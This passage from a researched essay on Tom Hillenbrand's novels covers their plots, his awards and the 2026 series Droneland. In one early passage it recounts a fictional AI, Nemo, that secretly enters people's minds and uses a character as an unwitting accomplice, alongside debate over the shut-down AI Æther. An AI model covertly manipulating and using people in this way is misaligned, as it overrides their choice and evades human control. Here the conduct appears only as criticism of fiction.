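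Turing II has made this work harder. UNANPAI's own sociologists believe the incident made many people want AI by reminding them that it was possible. Bittner finds this odd, since she took the incident as a warning. Doyle thinks Æther may have been on humanity's side and that people should perhaps build a new AI. His film mentions an Oxford professor who believes something similar, and asks whether it was right to destroy what was, in a sense, intelligent life.

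The later plot depends on a weakness in the agency's defences. Bittner and the head of the London office are both quants, so when they open a paper folder, its contents pass into a digital brain. Henderson recounts that an AI called Nemo can get into every quant's brain and makes Bittner its unwitting accomplice. Nemo has no body and needs people to act for it. It chooses Bittner because she changes bodies and sexes easily, much as it changes its own appearance. The final confrontation takes place inside a game, where neither the characters nor the reader can be sure who is a person and who is only a game figure.

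Nemo is far more intelligent than any human, but it misjudges people in small ways. Because it knows that Bittner likes beautiful bodies, it loads her into a stunning one and can't understand her complaint that the body is too perfect to be human.

Nemo uses Bittner without her knowledge, so she never gets to decide whether to hand over control. The publisher's line for *Qube*, "a future we no longer have the power to choose", describes her situation better than the blurb for *Hologrammatica*, which implies that people would make that decision.

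### Doyle's missing days

Doyle survives the shooting, and his case shows most clearly how mind, copy and body relate in these novels. On 25 March he has his brain scanned. He also buys a Qube for half a million Eurodollars and leaves instructions for doctors to use it if he suffers a serious head injury. He then travels widely, spending more than two weeks in space, and tells his producer that his story is earth-shattering. On 3 May, after the attack, surgeons remove his brain and start the copy.

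Doyle wakes up remembering his life up to the scan and nothing after it. He tells his producer that the missing memories won't return, as they might after amnesia, because his memories of the 38 days between the scan and the operation existed only in his old brain. He had kept his notes on paper so that nobody could hack them, but they burned with his flat on the night after the shooting. He can't remember what the story was about, but his producer knows that it concerned AI.

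The surgeon had expected to save the brain with fairly minor damage and was about to start when a lawyer appeared with Doyle's instructions. Half an hour later, a nurse tipped the brain into the recycler. Doyle had bought the copy to protect himself, but because of it he lost the discovery he had been risking his life for.

Nobody around Calvary Doyle doubts that he is still himself. But a reader could conclude that the man who made the discovery died on the operating table, and that a version of him from March took over his name and job. Even if quants think and feel like anyone else, as Bittner insists, that doesn't settle whether the new Doyle is the same person as the old one.

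The rules also vary a little between the books. In *Hologrammatica*, Singh assumes that if Perrotte stayed away from her body too long, doctors could restore her to it from a backup, minus her last three weeks. In *Qube*, the original body also dies, permanently. Henderson puts quants at about a tenth of the population in 2091, but in *Qube* there are only a few million, in line with the figure in *Hologrammatica*.

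### Thanatopia: dying more than once

The third novel returns to the question of what a copy is worth. In Vienna in December 2095, Chief Inspector Wenzel Landauer has the body of a poisoned young woman pulled from the Danube. Two days earlier, a second dead woman with the same face and DNA was found buried near Bratislava. Both seem to have been quants. The law requires a mark on the sole of every clone's left foot, but neither woman has one, so the police can't tell at first whether they have found two clones or a clone and its original.

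The difference determines which crime Landauer is investigating. Destroying a vessel may be only property damage, although Hillenbrand notes that the lawyers disagree. Landauer's assistant suggests that if both bodies are clones, the case may not belong to the murder squad, but Landauer has a feeling that one of them was real. Henderson had raised the same problem about the two earlier books, asking whether shooting one of many interchangeable bodies is still murder.

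Landauer is also puzzled that anyone would want a clone that looks exactly like its owner, since the point of a vessel is to be somebody else. KiWi's *Thanatopia* explains that he has come across the Deathers, a high-tech cult whose members repeatedly kill clones of themselves.

The method already appears in *Qube*. A Deather loads his mind into a clone and kills himself in it while a portable device records what his brain goes through. When he returns to his own body, he remembers dying, except for the last few seconds. Better software keeps shortening this gap. Torus at first takes the Deathers for depressed masochists, but changes his mind when he learns how they make these recordings. People who can alter a Cogit to study death might also be able to remove the 21-day limit, and then anyone rich enough could move to a fresh clone every few decades. The arms dealer, who got his software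 from a Deather, has already lasted 35 days in a vessel.

The experiment is a flawed way to learn about death, because whoever remembers it has survived. The recording can come very close to the end but can't show what it is like not to come back. If the copy in the clone counts as a separate person, that person dies for good and someone else gets the memory. The Deathers would then be killing someone each time, though they don't seem to see it that way.

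When Müller presented the book on Belgian radio's website in 2025, the question was whether people would want to live for ever if AI let them. This blurs the line between AI and copied minds, but the prologue does bring the two together. Percy follows his father, a scientist, to a chapel on a Greek island and watches him connect a small red cube to a projector. His father says the Lord's Prayer in Chittagonian, a language the family rarely uses. A voice greets the father by name, and he takes notes like an eager pupil while formulas and construction plans appear in the air. The equipment suggests that the voice belongs to an AI. If so, an intelligent man is already happily taking instructions from another AI a year after Æther's shutdown. Percy later receives a message from a sender identified as Anthony of Padua and jumps into the sea. In *Hologrammatica*, set nearly forty years later, Galahad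 is still looking for him.

### What Hillenbrand himself has said

Hillenbrand seems to have said little in public about real AI. From 2023 to 2026 he made no widely reported statement about its risks, who should control it, its regulation or what it means for writers. When Müller presented *Thanatopia* as a book about AI, she quoted reviewers' opinions, not his. His closest remarks are his undated comments to Deutsche Telekom about algorithms, which concern surveillance and prediction, not machines that escape human control.

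The novels don't show what Hillenbrand himself thinks about AI, because his characters disagree. Bittner thinks talk of a safe AI is nonsense, while Doyle thinks Æther may have been a friend.

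## Which prizes has he won, and how has his science fiction been received?

Two of Hillenbrand's science fiction novels have each won both a crime prize and a science fiction prize. *Drohnenland* won both in 2015, and *Hologrammatica* won one in 2018 and the other in 2019. *Qube* doesn't seem to have won any prizes. *Thanatopia* came second in a vote where only first place wins the prize.

| Year | Novel | Award | Result |
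|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Drohnenland* | Friedrich Glauser Prize, best crime novel | Won |
| 2015 | *Drohnenland* | Kurd Laßwitz Preis, best German science fiction novel | Won |
| 2018 | *Hologrammatica* | Radio Bremen Crime Award | Won |
| 2019 | *Hologrammatica* | Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, best novel | Won |
| 2019 | *Hologrammatica* | Seraph, best book | Shortlisted |
| 2026 | *Thanatopia* | Kurd Laßwitz Preis, best German science fiction novel | Second place, no prize |

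### The two prizes for Drohnenland

Hillenbrand's website dates both of *Drohnenland*'s prizes to 2014. That can't be right for the Kurd Laßwitz Preis, named after an early German science fiction writer. The 2014 awards honoured works from 2013, and Wolfgang Jeschke's *Dschiheads* won best novel, according to *Kurd Laßwitz Award Winners* (2014), a report in the American science fiction magazine *Locus*. *Drohnenland* came out in May 2014, so it could not compete until 2015. The German science fiction writer Buhlert (2015) reported on 15 June that it had just won.

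The evidence for the Glauser's date is thinner. KiWi dates both prizes to 2015, while Hillenbrand dates both to 2014 in a single sentence. He is a year early on the other prize, so he is probably a year early on the Glauser too, giving the year the book appeared instead of the year he won.

The Glauser is a prize for crime writers, named after Friedrich Glauser, the Swiss novelist who wrote the Sergeant Studer books. According to BRF, the organiser, Syndikat, is an association of about 750 crime authors from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and it presents the prizes at its travelling festival, the Criminale. A jury chose *Drohnenland* as best novel, but neither Hillenbrand nor his publisher quotes the jury's reasons.

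People in the trade also choose the winner of the Kurd Laßwitz Preis, but by ballot. Authors, translators, editors, publishers, illustrators and specialist journalists who work professionally in the German-speaking countries vote on the previous year's science fiction. The winner receives no money. Voters award points without stating reasons, so nobody can say why they as a group preferred *Drohnenland*.

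Laura Caton won the Gutekunst Prize for Emerging Translators in 2016 with a sample translation of the novel into English.

### Hologrammatica, and a second place for Thanatopia

The Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, which the Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD, founded in 1955) has awarded since 1985, works differently from the Kurd Laßwitz Preis. A committee of volunteers tries to read all the science fiction published in German and then picks the winner, according to SFCD's *The German Science Fiction Award (Information in English)*. A novel is eligible if it was originally written in German and first published professionally in the previous year. The winner receives 1,000 euros and a medal. The club has translated the speeches praising its 2017 winners into English, but none about *Hologrammatica*, and its English account of the prize doesn't explain why the novel won.

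No Hillenbrand novel has won both science fiction prizes. In 2015 the club's committee chose Markus Orths's *Alpha & Omega*, and in 2019 the professionals preferred Andreas Eschbach's *NSA*, according to Locus' *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2019). Eschbach's book is also about surveillance and imagines a Nazi state with computers and mobile phones. Such a split isn't surprising, since a few volunteers who have read nearly everything decide one prize and scores of busy professionals decide the other. Still, both prizes went to *Dschiheads* in 2014.

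*Hologrammatica* also did well with crime fiction judges. KiWi's entry for the novel lists the Radio Bremen award and fourth place among the best crime novels of April 2018, a ranking published by a Frankfurt Sunday newspaper and the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur. The novel was also shortlisted for the Seraph, a prize for fantastic literature.

*Thanatopia* came a distant second in the novel category in 2026. According to the Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026), Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* won with 204 points, while *Thanatopia* had 129, three more than Aiki Mira's *Denial of Service*. Westerboer's 75-point lead was larger than the gap between second and sixth place. Professionals had made 94 nominations for 41 novels, and the ten named most often went on the ballot after consultation with a selection committee. Of the 116 people who voted that year, 91 voted in this category. The organisers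 say they award no second or third prizes and number the novels only to show the order of points, so *Thanatopia* won no prize as runner-up.

### One book, two genres

*Drohnenland* could win both a crime prize and a science fiction prize because a novel can belong to more than one genre. Critics apply the label "crime fiction" broadly. In *Sichtbar unsichtbar*, a study of German-language crime reviewing and prizes, Reimers (2020) counted whatever critics read as crime fiction, including novels in which the crime hardly matters. *Drohnenland* fits the label more easily, with a murder, an inspector and the word *Kriminalroman* on the cover.

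The two awards show that both crime writers and people who work in science fiction accepted the book as one of theirs. The crime writers needed a convincing investigation, while the science fiction professionals could have marked the book down if the future had been only a backdrop. It probably helped that Hillenbrand made the investigation depend on the futuristic setting, since the inspector can't solve the murder without working out how far to trust a computed crime scene.

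The crime prize may have been the harder one to win. According to German trade figures cited by Reimers, there were 3,735 printed crime and suspense titles in 2016, whereas the professionals who nominated science fiction in 2026 named only 41 novels. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes books that nobody would enter for a prize. Newspapers also help German crime writers less than one might expect, since 65 percent of the crime reviews in the three years Reimers examined dealt with translations. Recognition from colleagues can therefore make a difference.

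### A series without its author

*Droneland*, a six-part series based on *Drohnenland*, started on 8 October 2026 on MagentaTV, Deutsche Telekom's streaming service. The public broadcaster ZDF plans to show it from 2027. Knauth (2026) reports in *KI, Überwachung und die Frage nach Macht*, written for the news agency dpa, that the crew filmed in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Luxembourg from May to August 2025. Max Zähle and Félix Koch directed the series. Syrreal Cats in Berlin, Topkapi Series in the Netherlands, Enter Film in Poland and the Iris Group in Luxembourg produced it.

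Nicolas Steil of Iris wrote the scripts. Readers of the Kieffer novels are waiting for him to film those, but he has filmed a different Hillenbrand book first. The reviewers credit Hillenbrand only with the novel, and he seems to have had no part in writing or directing the series.

Steil changed a good deal. The inspector, now called Aart Westerfeld and played by Oliver Masucci, no longer works for Europol. He is a traumatised veteran who deals in scrap and lives in a former bank vault in Dresden, a city largely in ruins after a war. He is hunting the Sons of Night, a terrorist network he blames for the death of his wife Ellen, an AI researcher. After he repeatedly breaks the law, Europol's chief, Katarina Kush, lets him choose between prison and helping to solve a politician's murder. Ava Bittman, the analyst in the novel, becomes Nina Bittmann, an agent who trusts the Mirrorspace completely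 until she begins to doubt it.

Freitag points out that neither the family story nor Kush is in the book. The technology magnate John Tallan does appear in the novel, where he makes everyone's networked glasses. In the series he is a sinister trillionaire, and Knauth describes a technology founder who wants total control and offers people a virtual world called Eidolon while hiding that it can kill them. The series also replaces the novel's vote on a constitution with the election of a president for a united Europe.

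The series also makes a less obvious change to the gadgets. Zähle told dpa that the directors had deliberately chosen a less technological world, in which the population has only old mobile phones. In the novel, people wear the specs because they are useful, and so help to record one another. People with old phones contribute much less, so the surveillance looks more like something the state does to them. This makes the series easier to follow, but it loses some of the novel's point about convenience.

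### What the critics made of it

Freitag thinks the series goes far beyond its source. The producers, he says, turned a fairly classic crime novel into a European conspiracy thriller and added the family story. He calls the result bad-tempered but colossally well equipped. The sets, costumes and computer images impressed him, and he found the Mirrorspace astonishingly believable. He was not impressed by the gloom. Luxembourg gleams in the series, but Dresden is almost always dark, even by day, and he sees in this a very German weakness for institutional misery.

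He also doubts the premise. The series takes place around 2040, which leaves the European Union 14 years to become a centralised state while parties hostile to it are growing in nearly all of its 27 members. He accepts this as the right of visionary science fiction. The objection also applies to the novel, though Hillenbrand gave his Union longer to form, from 2014 to 2045.

In the science fiction magazine Tor Online, Lars Schmeink compared how the novel and the series treat surveillance. He writes that the novel seemed far more prophetic and radical because it appeared in 2014, while the series is sharper about the urgent problems that arise when power meets new technology. His praise for the novel is as much about its date as its writing, since a police force that relies on AI was a stranger idea in 2014 than in 2026. Tor Online is also not wholly disinterested, because its publisher, Fischer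 Tor, belongs to the same group as Hillenbrand's own publisher.

Schmeink is most interested in the series' question of whether the state may shoot a man because a computer calculates that he will become a terrorist. Hillenbrand had already rejected even imprisoning someone on that basis.

### Is 75 percent reliable enough?

The series sets a 75 percent threshold for reconstructions because the data never cover all of reality. Schmeink calls the missing quarter hallucination. He worries about a murder arrest made on that basis, but worries even more about an AI that orders a drone to kill.

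A score of 75 percent could instead be the share of a scene that rests on recordings, so it needn't mean that one arrest in four hits the wrong person. If a reconstruction of a man being shot in a hotel room consists of 100 details, for example, cameras and sensors recorded 75 of them and the computer filled in the other 25.

If a camera filmed the killer's face as he fired, the 25 gaps may only be the carpet, the curtains and the position of the chairs. The computer could get them all wrong and the police would still arrest the right man. But the cameras may instead have recorded the carpet and the chairs perfectly and missed the face. If ten guests could have entered the room and nothing in the data separates them, a computer that gives the killer one of their faces will be wrong nine times out of ten. The risk of arresting an innocent person is then 90 percent, compared with close to zero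 in the first case, even though the score is 75 percent in both.

If the score is instead the probability that the reconstruction shows the right person, a quarter of arrests would be wrong if every case scored exactly 75 percent and the police looked at nothing else. But 75 percent is the minimum, and other evidence can change the odds a great deal. For example, if the killer must have picked up a rare fibre that only one innocent person in a hundred would have, finding it on the suspect's coat raises the odds that he is guilty from 3 to 1 to 300 to 1, or about 99.7 percent. This works only if the fibre is independent of the reconstruction. If the computer used the fibre to choose the suspect, the police would be counting it twice.

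Even so, the threshold isn't safe. An investigator needs to know which details the computer invented, and a single score can't identify them. The threshold is also little protection against forgery. If the score measures how much of a scene comes from recordings, a forged recording counts as much as a genuine one, and a well-made fake could even raise the score. In both versions of the story, the main danger is that somebody has tampered with the data.

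### Did Hillenbrand foresee the present?

Critics praised the future imagined in *Drohnenland* early on. Apple Books' listing for the English edition, which Hillenbrand published himself in 2018, quotes *Technology Review*, which found the plausibility of this future the scariest thing about the book. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* thought it high time for such a novel, now that Orwell had aged a little. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they show only that some reviewers were enthusiastic. By 2026 the praise had grown. Eric Leimann (2026) wrote in a review of the series for the television guide Prisma that people regard the novel as visionary and that it foresaw a present of ubiquitous drones, big data and possible AI terror.

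Much of this was already visible when the book came out. Snowden had exposed mass surveillance the year before. Police in Los Angeles were using software to forecast where crimes would happen, and Google had begun selling networked glasses to testers in 2013. David Cameron had promised a referendum on Britain's membership of the EU in January 2013. Even the idea of arresting people before they commit a crime was familiar from the film *Minority Report* (2002), which Schmeink mentions. Hillenbrand's achievement was to combine these elements and ask how a murder inquiry would work in such a world.

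Some of his extrapolations have held up well. Britain left the EU in 2020, and police in several countries now use drones for everyday work. His best guess may be that Terry would fill gaps in the data with inventions that look as solid as the facts, as generative AI does today. Schmeink credits Hillenbrand with noticing in 2014 that a computed reality need not match the real one.

Drones have developed rather differently from those in the novel. Schmeink observes that people now mostly associate them with the war in Ukraine and with threats to airports and other infrastructure, which means drones used against states. The novel is mainly about drones that a state uses on its own population, although smugglers in the book have some too.

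The larger changes Hillenbrand imagined haven't happened. No police force can walk through a continuous copy of Europe, most people don't wear networked glasses, and nation states still control their own police and armies. The real EU has outlawed part of what Terry does. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, though it still allows forecasts of where crime will happen. The novel is set in 2045, 19 years from now, so some of this may still happen. Hillenbrand called the book a worst-case scenario, so it wouldn't be a failed prediction if it didn't come true.
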